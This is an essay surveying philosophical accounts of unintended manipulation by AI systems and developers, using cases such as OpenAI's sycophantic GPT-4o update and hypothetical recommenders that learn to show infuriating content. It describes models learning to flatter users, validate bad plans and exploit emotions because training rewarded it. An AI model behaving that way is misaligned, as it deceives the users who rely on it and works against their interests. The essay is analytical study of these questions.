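# Manipulation and structural influence by AI systems and their developers without deliberate steering

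## What it means to influence people without steering them

AI systems and the companies that build them can change what people believe, want and do without anyone choosing that result. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what to call such influence and who, if anyone, has done wrong when it causes harm. In one well-documented case, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 to GPT-4o, the language model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

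OpenAI unintentionally trained a model that flattered its users. The company's guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Staff had made a set of changes to the model's training, each of which looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable results and released the model.

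The episode involved many decisions, and even a faint warning, but no one decided to make anyone more confident in a bad idea. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes the general problem as how to evaluate influence that arises "without an identifiable human intention that accounts for it".

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The ordinary words for influence developed to describe how people deal with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. If he gives her reasons, he is using rational persuasion. If he uses force, or threatens her until she has no acceptable alternative, he is coercing her. He can also charm her, exaggerate the advantages of doing what he wants, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she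 relies on his. People commonly call these last tactics manipulation, meaning influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that they usually think is objectionable.

The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Persuasion, on this view, does neither, because it gives the person reasons to consider.

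The exact definition of manipulation is disputed, but it can't include every influence other than reasons and threats. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview gives the panel almost no evidence of what he is like on a working day, and he threatens nobody, yet it would be odd to say that he manipulated them. People disagree about other cases. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. The figures are equivalent, and the surgeon has to present them one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a lively debate and no consensus on whether a surgeon who picks the wording for its effect manipulates the patient.

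Some AI researchers use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour, which makes manipulation a kind of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses the word this way. The three-way contrast depends on the narrower sense, in which persuading someone means giving them reasons.

Whichever tactic Irving picks, he wants something from Tonya. Many definitions of manipulation also assume that the manipulator wants something, without discussing that assumption. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* includes the word "deliberately" in its definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, that manipulation usually means influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without that person's full awareness. In the same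 chapter, they describe "unintended manipulative effects" of AI-generated content. The two phrases are hard to reconcile unless something other than a person can have the goal, or a manipulative effect can exist without a manipulator.

### Steering, and what is left without it

Deliberate steering means influencing people in a way chosen to bring about a particular change in what they think or do. It is broader than manipulation and includes acts nobody objects to, such as a passenger warning the driver of an obstacle in the road. Michael Klenk, a philosopher who writes on online manipulation, uses this example in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) to make the point that influence is not wrong in itself. Someone who steers has an aim, but the means may or may not be decent.

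Influence without an aim takes several forms, and some of it is accidental. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with. He suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger caused this desire without engaging Daniel's reason at all, but the effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way.

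Side effects are different because someone could have foreseen them. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. If she puts the crisps there only because their box fits that shelf, more people may eat crisps, even though she didn't consider that effect.

Learned behaviour is harder to classify as deliberate or accidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries variations in the content, layout and notifications of an online platform and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on the site. The algorithm may well keep influences that people would call manipulation if a designer had chosen them. No designer chose them, but they are not accidental either, because the algorithm kept each one after it increased the target behaviour.

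Finally, a company can change what others do merely by the position it holds in a market. If most customers buy through one shop, manufacturers will design their packaging for its shelves without the shop having to ask. A position that leads others to adapt in this way is a structural advantage.

A case can shift from one of these categories to another. Suppose the cafeteria manager notices after a week that crisps are selling well, and leaves them where they are. She did not put them there to sell crisps, but she now knows what the arrangement does and is keeping it. The same shift can happen with any system that a company monitors. Accounts of intention differ on how much knowledge and toleration it takes for a side effect to count as a choice.

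### How training produces behaviour that nobody chose

Developers of modern AI systems mostly don't write the instructions their systems follow, as programmers of conventional software do. As Bengio and colleagues explain, these systems learn from data: a network of simple processing units turns an input into an output, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units to improve the output by some measure. When that measure is a number that training pushes the system to increase, such as watch time or users' approval ratings, it is called the reward. The developer chooses the reward and the data, and saying that a system has "learned" a behaviour means only that these adjustments produced it.

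A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. There are far too many candidates for anyone to sort by hand, so the software ranks them by prediction. X (2026), the social network, has published code for its main feed. For each candidate post, a model that has learned from users' past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it, linger on it, and also to mute or block its author. The feed then ranks posts by a weighted sum:

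$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A pleasant post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post that infuriates the same reader, with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, so it ranks higher, even though the formula has no rule about anger. X's engineers say they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so they choose which actions count and how much, and the model predicts which posts will produce those actions.

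Choosing what to measure can go wrong in ordinary ways. YouTube at first relied on clicks. By 2011 its engineers had realised that people looking for footage of a Wimbledon match kept clicking on videos that turned out to show a fan talking in a bedroom. In 2012 they added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching things they later regret, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of those who didn't respond. Each revision corrected a mismatch between the measure and what the company had wanted it to represent. YouTube now gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of its system's two goals.

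A chatbot's model first learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text, and its developer then trains it on examples of good answers. The stage that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. When the scores come from people's judgements, either directly or through a model that predicts those judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI says the qualities it tries to reward include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

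A trained system can depart from its developers' wishes because its reward records that a number went up but not why. If users give a thumbs-up to both correct answers and flattering ones, training reinforces both. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that gains engagement by drawing users into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on it. The system has an incentive to do this in the sense that doing it raises its reward in training, but it may never learn to do it if it has too little data or too short a training run.

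A language model can also learn to manipulate people through imitation, without being rewarded for influence. People flatter, nag and mislead each other in writing, and a model trained on that writing may reproduce these tactics.

### Five test cases

Rival accounts of unintended influence are easiest to compare on fixed cases.

1. The video feed. A company trains a recommender system on watch time. Outrage keeps people watching, so the system learns to show them infuriating videos, which no engineer had in mind.
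2. The flattering assistant. A developer trains a chatbot on users' approval ratings. Users approve of answers that agree with them, and the chatbot learns to agree, including with people who are about to make a mistake.
3. The sponsored answer. A developer instructs its assistant to mention paying partners when a user asks what to buy. Some users end up with a worse deal than they would otherwise have found, but nobody decides which ones.
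4. The shared default. Millions of people use the same shopping assistant, which has a slight tendency to pick whichever product comes first in a list. Nobody chose the tendency or wanted it, and it moves sales across the whole market.
5. The indispensable supplier. Schools, firms and government offices come to depend on one developer's models. When the developer changes its terms, they rewrite their own rules and lesson plans to fit, and the developer never asks them to.

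The video feed resembles a hypothetical in Cardiff University's post, where an Instagram engineer trains an algorithm to find videos of interest and it selects extremist propaganda, which some users enjoy and others find "repulsive but engrossing". The feed is not meant to depict YouTube, which denies that such material pays and reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. The flattering assistant simplifies the GPT-4o episode, in which approval was only one of several signals. As for the sponsored answer, Bengio and colleagues note that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI chats. The shared default and the indispensable supplier are invented examples.

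These cases differ in ways that will matter. The video feed and the flattering assistant are rewarded for their effect on people. The shopping assistant's tendency has no such explanation, and would exist even if it never affected a sale. The sponsored answer comes closest to deliberate steering, since the developer wants to send customers to its partners, though it doesn't want any particular customer to lose by it. In the supplier case, it is difficult to point to anything the developer does to anyone.

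There are four competing views of cases like these. The first is that manipulation requires intention, so influence that nobody intended may be harmful but isn't manipulation. The second is that influence can be manipulation without any intention, either because of the function it serves or because someone chose the means without caring whether it shows people good reasons. On the third view, common in computer science, the question is whether training incentives reward a system for changing people. The fourth, structural view is that the real problem is how options, power, knowledge and resources are distributed, and that this problem could persist even if there were no manipulation.

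The first two views disagree about whether influence must have an aim to be manipulative, and whether the fact that a behaviour persists because it works on people can substitute for an aim. The incentive approach raises the question of whether anyone needs to settle what "manipulative" means before changing the training. On the structural view, unlike the other three, there can be something to object to even without an act by a person or a machine.

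## The view that manipulation requires an intention

Philosophers have usually defined manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do. By that definition, a video feed that has learned to enrage its viewers manipulates them only if some person, or the feed itself, has the right kind of aim. Jongepier and Klenk, who surveyed the debate for a book on online manipulation, treat it as an open question whether manipulation must be intentional.

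### Why an aim seems to matter

Manipulation may depend on what is in the influencer's head, as lying does. A local who has mixed up two streets might send a tourist the wrong way to the station and make him miss his train, but the local hasn't lied. If the local had known the right way, the same words would have been a lie, though the tourist would have been no worse off. The comparison with lying isn't decisive, because an out-of-date road sign can mislead a driver without having any beliefs. Someone who thinks manipulation requires an intention has to show that "manipulate" works like "lie" and not like "mislead".

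One argument for this view is that nobody, including the surgeon and the cafeteria manager, can avoid influencing people by means other than reasons. If all such influence were manipulation, the word would be useless as a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on a packed underground train with a rival for the same job. Some jostling is inevitable, and Jones takes advantage of it to bump the rival out of the door just as it closes. A passenger who stumbled into the rival just as hard would owe him an apology, but Jones has done something of a different kind because he pushed him on purpose.

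Another argument is that people who discover that someone manipulated them often object to having been used, even if they lost nothing by it. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom the encyclopedia quotes, writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and a lever needs someone to pull it. A week of grey weather may lower a person's opinion of a job offer without his noticing, and he may regret turning it down, but he can't object that the weather used him.

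### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum published an influential account of manipulation by technology in 2019. In their view, to manipulate people is to influence them covertly, in a way they aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Their definition of online manipulation, quoted in Klenk and Hancock's *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), adds that the influence works "by targeting and exploiting decision-making vulnerabilities". Susser and his co-authors are thinking of companies that compile detailed profiles of people's behaviour, which advertisers can use to work out when and how to intervene.

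That definition doesn't mention intention, but it has to exclude the weather, whose influence is also hidden. The words "targeting" and "exploiting" exclude it if they have their ordinary sense, in which people target a weakness on purpose. In a thinner sense, software "targets" whatever raises its score, and the definition then covers the video feed too. So the hidden influence account supports an intention requirement only if the two verbs have their ordinary sense. Its explanation of why manipulation is bad doesn't settle which sense is meant. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that manipulation can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, for reasons that aren't their own, and an unintended influence could do that too.

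The account also has trouble with tactics that everyone can see, such as nagging and guilt trips. Its defenders can reply that these are either coercion or persuasion by bad reasons. Radim Bělohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* argues instead that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions, so the influence can be obvious as long as the purpose is hidden. On this view, manipulation requires an intention because there must be one to hide. Users of the flattering assistant may not know that it agrees with them because agreement scored well in training, but they can be unaware of this cause without anyone hiding a purpose from them. Nagging is a problem for Bělohrad's version too, since a teenager who nags her parents for a phone is open about what she wants.

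### Trickery and mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators lead people astray by the manipulators' own standards. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) states the idea precisely as the claim that one person manipulates another if and only if she intentionally influences his beliefs, desires or emotions so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what she considers ideal for him. On this account, ideal beliefs are true and relevant, ideal desires fit what a person believes he has reason to do, and ideal emotions draw his attention to what matters most. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello because he makes him jealous while knowing that the jealousy is unwarranted.

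Noggle uses the influencer's standards because he sees problems with the alternatives. He doubts that emotions have an objective standard, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. If the target's standards decided the matter, influencers who didn't know those standards could never tell whether they were manipulating anyone. Using the influencer's standards also preserves the parallel with lying, which depends on what the speaker believes to be true.

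The influencer's own beliefs therefore determine what counts as leading someone astray, so the intention requirement rules out more than accidents. Noggle accepts the odd result that a racist who sincerely thinks racial fear is appropriate does not manipulate the people in whom he stirs it up. Werner imagines a more extreme case, Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state of everyone else is whatever serves Egon. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but on this account he never manipulates them, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal. Werner finds this implausible and argues that the account must specify more fully which of an influencer's beliefs count as beliefs about what is good for the other person. The account has even less basis for calling a chatbot manipulative if the chatbot has no view of what its users ought to believe.

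In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether a manipulator must want the target to end up in a faulty state of mind, or only in a particular state that happens to be faulty. The distinction matters for the sponsored answer, where the developer wants users to choose its partners but doesn't aim to make them choose badly. On the first, stricter reading, the developer tricks nobody. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because that wins elections. She seems to be manipulating them, yet she isn't trying to make anyone believe something false or reason badly. Klenk takes such cases to show that manipulation doesn't require trickery, and he looks instead at what manipulators fail to care about.

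The trickery account also has difficulty explaining manipulation by pressure. In another of Klenk's examples, a husband tells his wife to eat the meal he has cooked or he will hurt himself. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle answers that this sort of pressure works only if the target acts akratically (against her own better judgement). He therefore counts giving in as a mistake, like holding a false belief, and describes manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to make a mistake".

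Defining manipulation as an attempt implies that the manipulator has an aim. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, defines it slightly differently, as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. This definition, his mistake account, describes how an influence works and does not require anyone to be attempting anything. A recommender that kept people watching past the point where they wanted to stop would seem to satisfy it. An intention requirement would have to be added, and Noggle's explanation of why manipulation is wrong gives little reason to add one. He traces the badness of manipulation to the badness of mistakes, which are bad for the person who makes them whether or not someone else planned them. Critics have said that this explanation misses the sense of violation that people feel. That sense of violation is the best evidence that intention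 matters, so the mistake account supports the intention view less than the earlier definition did.

### Agency turned to someone else's ends

Massimo Renzo's account gives intention the largest role. According to the encyclopedia's summary of his 2025 account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short, either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. The manipulator relies on their ability to reason rather than disabling it, and uses their deliberation to carry out his plan.

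Renzo thinks this explains what is wrong with manipulation. The manipulator uses someone as a means in a special way, by taking over the capacity with which she pursues her own ends and making it serve his. Renzo thinks this is true even when the manipulator is being kind. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Irving is helping Tonya reach her own goal, but Renzo says Irving is still imposing an end on her, namely that she should reach it.

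If this is what makes manipulation wrong, removing the intention removes the wrong, because nobody's ends have taken over anyone's agency. Renzo's account is therefore the best support for the view. It still leaves room for argument about companies, which do have ends. The company behind the video feed wants watch time, and its viewers' choices supply it. But the company did not interfere intentionally, since it never set out to make anyone respond badly to their reasons and would presumably have been just as happy if viewers had stayed for good reasons.

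### How far the requirement can be loosened

Few manipulators have a plan as clear as Iago's. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that the manipulator aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how he does it. A salesman who says whatever will close the deal, without caring whether it is true or relevant, can manipulate a customer without wanting to confuse him. Baron adds that a manipulator may be unaware of having the aim.

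Kate Manne gives an example of this last possibility. Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who she feels pay her too little attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. In Manne's telling, it is plausible both that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty and that she has no conscious intention of doing so. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. A stricter philosopher can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but will then have trouble accounting for small children, who often seem manipulative before they can make complicated plans.

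The example of Joan shows that an intention need not be conscious, but not that manipulation requires no intention, because the example works only if something in her, such as hurt or resentment, explains why she sends the presents. If she sent them purely out of generosity and the guilt were an unlucky result, few people would call her manipulative.

On Baron's version, some companies may count as manipulators. The developer of the video feed aims to influence its users' behaviour, since it wants them to keep watching. If it knows that its system may learn bad ways of achieving this and trains it anyway, it seems reckless about the means. The case of the flattering assistant is less clear. A developer that trains on approval may want users to approve, or it may want good answers and use approval to measure them. In the second case it isn't trying to get users to do anything in particular,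 so carelessness about the measure would not be manipulation on Baron's terms.

### What is left to say about a trained system

Someone who keeps the intention requirement can simply deny that the system manipulates. According to the encyclopedia, many people will probably find this unappealing.

Sven Nyholm suggests a milder description, that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influence. Others allow that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, and Jessica Pepp and her co-authors have developed their own version of this idea. Such loose talk is common and mostly harmless, as when people say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, but it matters which features of manipulation carry over. If an influence is bad because it is hidden or causes mistakes, a manipulation-like influence can be just as bad as manipulation. If it is bad because someone uses another person's agency for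 his own ends, as Renzo thinks, a manipulation-like influence lacks the feature that makes manipulation bad.

Another option is to attribute the manipulation to the designer, which is easy when the designer wanted the influence and the software carries it out. To cover unintended influence, the encyclopedia suggests a looser requirement, on which an algorithm is manipulative when and because its designer did not take enough care to keep it from treating people manipulatively. This requirement is much weaker than Baron's, which still includes an aim. An engineer who only wanted a tidy layout and never thought about its effect on users could, on this view, have built a manipulative product. The view almost abandons the intention requirement and resembles Klenk's proposal that manipulation consists in indifference to whether one's influence shows people good reasons.

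### Could the system itself have the intention?

All of this assumes that only people have aims. Some researchers have tried to define intention so that it could apply to software without first settling whether software has a mind. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal test in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They describe an agent by its beliefs about what causes what, its utility $U$ (a number for how good it takes each result to be) and the actions open to it. Roughly, an agent that does $a$ intends to affect an outcome $O$ if

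$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \max_{a'}\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ O \text{ fixed at } O_a]$$

where $O_a$ is what the outcome would be after $a$, and $a'$ ranges over the alternatives. In words: if the outcome were going to be the same anyway, the agent could have done at least as well with some other action. To intend a particular result, the agent must also think that result possible and rate it at least as highly as the other results it thinks possible.

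Suppose for now that the flattering assistant's utility is the chance that the user approves of its answer. A user asks about putting his savings into a café with doubtful prospects. In this example, with invented numbers, praise gets approval 90% of the time and criticism 60%. If the chance of approval were fixed at 90% whatever the assistant wrote, criticism would give it the same utility as praise, so the assistant intends to affect approval.

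Whether the assistant intends to make the user more confident in his plan depends on why users approve of praise. Suppose they approve because praise has made them more confident. Criticism would then also score 90% if their confidence were held at the higher level, and the assistant intends the confidence as a means to approval. If users just enjoy praise, criticism would still score 60% with confidence held at that level, and their extra confidence is a side effect. The conversation and its effect on the user's finances would be the same in both cases.

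Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) draws its definition of direct intent from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action may cause it, and aims at or desires it. The assistant could have written a different answer. It may be able to infer from the user's next message that he has grown more confident, and it can probably explain, if asked, that praise has this effect. The difficult condition is whether the assistant aims at or desires the user's greater confidence.

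The approval score shapes the model during training, but the finished model need not represent approval at all, let alone want it. It may have learned a habit of agreeing. This is also a problem for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, which takes the agent's utility as given, because nobody knows a language model's utility. Researchers could try to run the test by experiment, for instance by telling the model that the user has already made up his mind and seeing whether it still flatters him. But the new instruction changes the model's input in other ways, so a different answer might be a response to the wording. If the flattery continued, that might show only that the habit is strong. Asking the model why it agreed would not settle the question either, since the same training shaped its explanation.

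Recent work on language models and intention is mostly about whether the models' words mean anything, not about manipulation. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think that using a name may require only a lightweight intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can or can't have such an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that speakers often need more specific intentions, for instance to settle which of two things an ambiguous word refers to. But it agrees that a speaker may have these intentions without being able to report them. If so, a model's inability to reliably describe its aims wouldn't prove that it has none, any more than Joan's would.

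In philosophy, "intentionality" also means being about something, and a system could have it without having any aims. Jumbly Grindrod argues that language models' words are about the world because the models produce them by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and things outside. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if Grindrod is right, it doesn't follow that the models do this intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. That is a reason not to assume that the flattering assistant manipulates anyone on its own account, but it doesn't show that no system could.

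### Wrongs that are not manipulation

The obvious objection is that this view excuses the influence that reaches the most people. It counts Iago's deception of Othello as manipulation, but not the unintended influence of a recommender system, which may affect millions of viewers.

Defenders can answer that an influence may be wrong without being manipulation. A developer that releases a chatbot without testing it for flattery may have been careless towards people who rely on it, and the man with the café can complain about that without proving that anyone tried to change his mind. Sophie Gibert gives this answer some support by arguing that even wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. If she is correct, deciding that an influence isn't manipulation doesn't settle whether it wronged anyone. But Renzo's defenders can't use her argument, because they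 think manipulation is a distinctive wrong.

The reply answers the charge of excusing harm, but whether an influence is called manipulation still has practical effects. Klenk and Hancock point out that manipulative technologies would fall under different policies from other technologies, and they think this is right. If a rule forbids manipulation and manipulation requires an intention, a company is less likely to break the rule the less it knows about how its system gets results. Baron's version partly removes that advantage, because a company that wants more watch time and avoids learning how its feed increases it is being reckless about the means. His version does not cover the shared default, where the assistant shifts sales across a whole market without anyone wanting it to.

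## Views on which manipulation needs no intention

Baron's version of the intention requirement is loose, but it still requires someone who wants to influence people. Other philosophers have dropped the requirement and define manipulation by what an influence does to people or by why it exists. An influence can meet either definition without anyone having planned it.

### Defining manipulation by its effect

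Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically in a way that is against her interests. Noggle's early account is similar, except that what counts as falling short depends on the influencer's own standards. The difference matters in one of Barnhill's cases, retold in Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021). Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike believes that Janice ought to feel this guilty, so on Noggle's early account he isn't manipulating her. On Barnhill's account he may be, if that much guilt is out of proportion.

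Allen Wood goes further and argues that there can be manipulation without a manipulator. His examples are the market and the institution of advertising, neither of which has a mind. Suppose, for example, that every firm advertises only because its competitors do. People may end up wanting many things they have little reason to want, although no firm planned that overall result. Wood also doesn't think manipulation requires secrecy. He argues that manipulative advertising often deceives nobody, which he finds "more appalling than reassuring".

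Baron replies that advertisers, rather than the institution of advertising, manipulate people. This reply requires little change to her account, because advertisers want sales and choose how to get them, and the account already covers people who are reckless about the means. The reply is less convincing when software picks the advertisements and the people who built it had no idea what it would pick.

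A definition based only on effects also includes too much. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson give two cases. Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks, mistakes a streak of mud on the pavement for a crack and avoids it. The mud has caused a false belief and her superstition has given her a pointless desire, so she has fallen short of two of Barnhill's ideals, but the mud hasn't manipulated her. The second case is Daniel, the recovering drinker. The stranger who looks like his former partner affects his desires directly and for the worse, but hasn't manipulated him either.

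Barnhill could perhaps exclude the mud by restricting her definition to acts by people. That restriction would not help with Daniel's case, because the stranger is a person, and it would also exclude software.

### Influence that exists because it works

Pepp and her co-authors keep Barnhill's focus on the influence and add a condition about why a feature or behaviour is present. They write in their post for Cardiff University that it is manipulative only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and is present partly because of this tendency.

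The mud fails this test. It may well fool superstitious people, but it is on the pavement because something dirty passed by, and it would be there even if nobody cared about cracks. If a prankster had painted the streak because he enjoyed watching people hop over it, its tendency to fool them would explain why it was there. The stranger at dinner fails for the same reason as the mud.

The result is different for an algorithm that selects advertisements. The hypothetical Instagram engineer's algorithm measures interest in a video by how long people watch it, and in an advertisement by how often they click on it. It learns to show Americans videos urging insurrection together with advertisements for guns. The combination provokes a visceral reaction that keeps people watching more of these videos than they would rationally have chosen to. The algorithm shows the combination because of that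 reaction, since it would have learned to show something else if earlier viewers had scrolled past. So the algorithm manipulates people, even though the engineer expected it only to find things that already interested them.

Joan also passes the test if the guilt her presents cause is part of why she sends them, whether or not she knows this. Pepp and her co-authors can therefore treat Joan and the algorithm alike without deciding whether either has an intention.

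The same algorithm might also keep recommending a cookery lesson because viewers find it useful and watch it to the end. It shows the lesson because of its effect on people, but that effect doesn't bypass their judgement, so the algorithm isn't manipulating them. This result is sensible, but it depends heavily on what "bypass" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if bypassing reason means influencing people without any input from deliberation, as subliminal messages supposedly do, then none of Irving's tactics qualifies, including the guilt trip. On a looser reading, the word covers too much. People usually accept what a credible source tells them without conscious reflection, as Klenk (2024) observes in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, and this is unlikely to be manipulation. For example, a website may show a weather forecast because visitors act on it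 without thinking further.

The phrase about people watching more than they would rationally have chosen suggests a better standard, which compares what people do with what they would have chosen on reflection. Applying it requires knowing what they would have chosen, which watch time doesn't record.

Some behaviour in living things also exists because it influences others. A baby's cry presumably evolved because it alarms adults into coming, without giving them an argument. Someone who accepts the explanatory condition can say that babies manipulate their parents, or that the alarm is an appropriate response to a reason, the baby's need. The second answer seems better, but it again relies on a standard for good and bad responses, which the condition doesn't supply.

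### Choosing a concept for what it can do

An opponent can object that this isn't what "manipulation" means. Pepp and her co-authors reply that we should choose the concept that best serves our purposes. People worry about algorithms because they may threaten users' autonomy and well-being, and they want to know who is responsible and how to prevent some of the harm. If manipulation requires an intention, an investigator has to ask what particular engineers had in mind, and in the Instagram case they had nothing sinister in mind. With an intention-free concept, the investigator can identify the algorithm as the manipulator and ask what precautions the company took before releasing it.

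Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering. Klenk distinguishes two tests of a definition. The narrow test is whether it captures all and only the cases of manipulation. The broad test also considers the practical and moral effects of using it. For example, a designer who thinks that manipulation is hidden influence may add a disclaimer and consider the problem solved, but a disclaimer doesn't help someone who is giving in to pressure. Klenk regards it as an open question how far usefulness should outweigh accuracy.

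He does give a reason not to let ordinary opinion settle what counts as manipulation. If an AI system persuaded its users that covert influence and induced mistakes were legitimate forms of persuasion, designers should not change their definition to agree with the users.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to humans, and he offers new definitions of both to support those standards. On this approach, someone could hold that manipulation requires intention in people but not in machines.

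Choosing a concept of manipulation for its usefulness is risky because the word keeps its old associations, and many people will understand it as a charge of scheming. If a regulator finds that a company's feed is "manipulative" in the new sense, the public may conclude that the company plotted against its users, which the finding doesn't support. Pepp and her co-authors have a good case for a word for influence that persists because it bypasses people's judgement, but it is less clear that the word should be "manipulation".

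### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account starts from the guilt trip, which works on Janice even though she can see exactly what her father is doing. If this is manipulation, then Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are wrong that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn 30 and starts seeing ads for baby products everywhere. She knows how the targeting works and that its purpose is profit, but she still starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

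Klenk also objects that, on the hidden influence account, people who see through a trick haven't been manipulated. A car salesman asks a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model. If the buyer notices the appeal to his pride, the account implies that the salesman didn't manipulate him, even though he did exactly what he would have done to a less attentive buyer. Klenk thinks this wrongly puts the burden on the buyer, and encourages governments to teach the public to spot tricks when they should be regulating the people who use them. Defenders could say that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, which would count the salesman as a manipulator but not Mike, who isn't trying to hide anything.

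What Mike and the salesman have in common, according to Klenk, is something they fail to care about. In 2021 he proposed that a person acts manipulatively if and only if

- he aims for someone to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Under Klenk's definition, a manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to the other person. This can be true of someone who is well aware of the other person's reasons. Parents may know that a small child has good reason to wear a coat, but get her into it with a song because an explanation wouldn't work. The definition counts this as manipulation, though Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

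Klenk first called such influence "careless". Klenk (2024) explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made readers picture a lazy manipulator, but many manipulators plan as carefully as Iago. They are indifferent only to whether their methods show people good reasons, so he now calls his account the indifference view.

The 2021 definition begins with an aim, so by itself it doesn't allow for manipulation without intention. Klenk's later work replaces the aim with a function. The influence must still be purposeful, meaning that it exists because of its effect on people, which excludes the mud and the stranger. The means must also not have been chosen for the purpose of revealing reasons, which excludes honest persuasion. Neither condition requires that anybody intended the effect.

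The "roach motel", a website design that makes it tedious to cancel a subscription, illustrates the functional reading. Its function can be to keep customers locked in even if no one at the company ever decided to trap them. The design may have come from an automated A/B test, in which software tries out versions of a page on visitors and installs the most successful one. The website's owner, who switched on the test, wanted more sales and may never have looked at the page it selected. Klenk thinks the owner can be said to act manipulatively, because he was indifferent to how the page would influence people.

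Baron could agree with Klenk about the shop owner, who wants something from his customers and is reckless about how he gets it. Klenk goes further than Baron when he suggests that the software itself functions manipulatively. In his example, YouTube's "watch next" suggestions serve to keep people engaged, and the system selects videos without regard to whether they give anyone a reason to watch. On this reading, one can call a recommender system manipulative without first investigating its designers.

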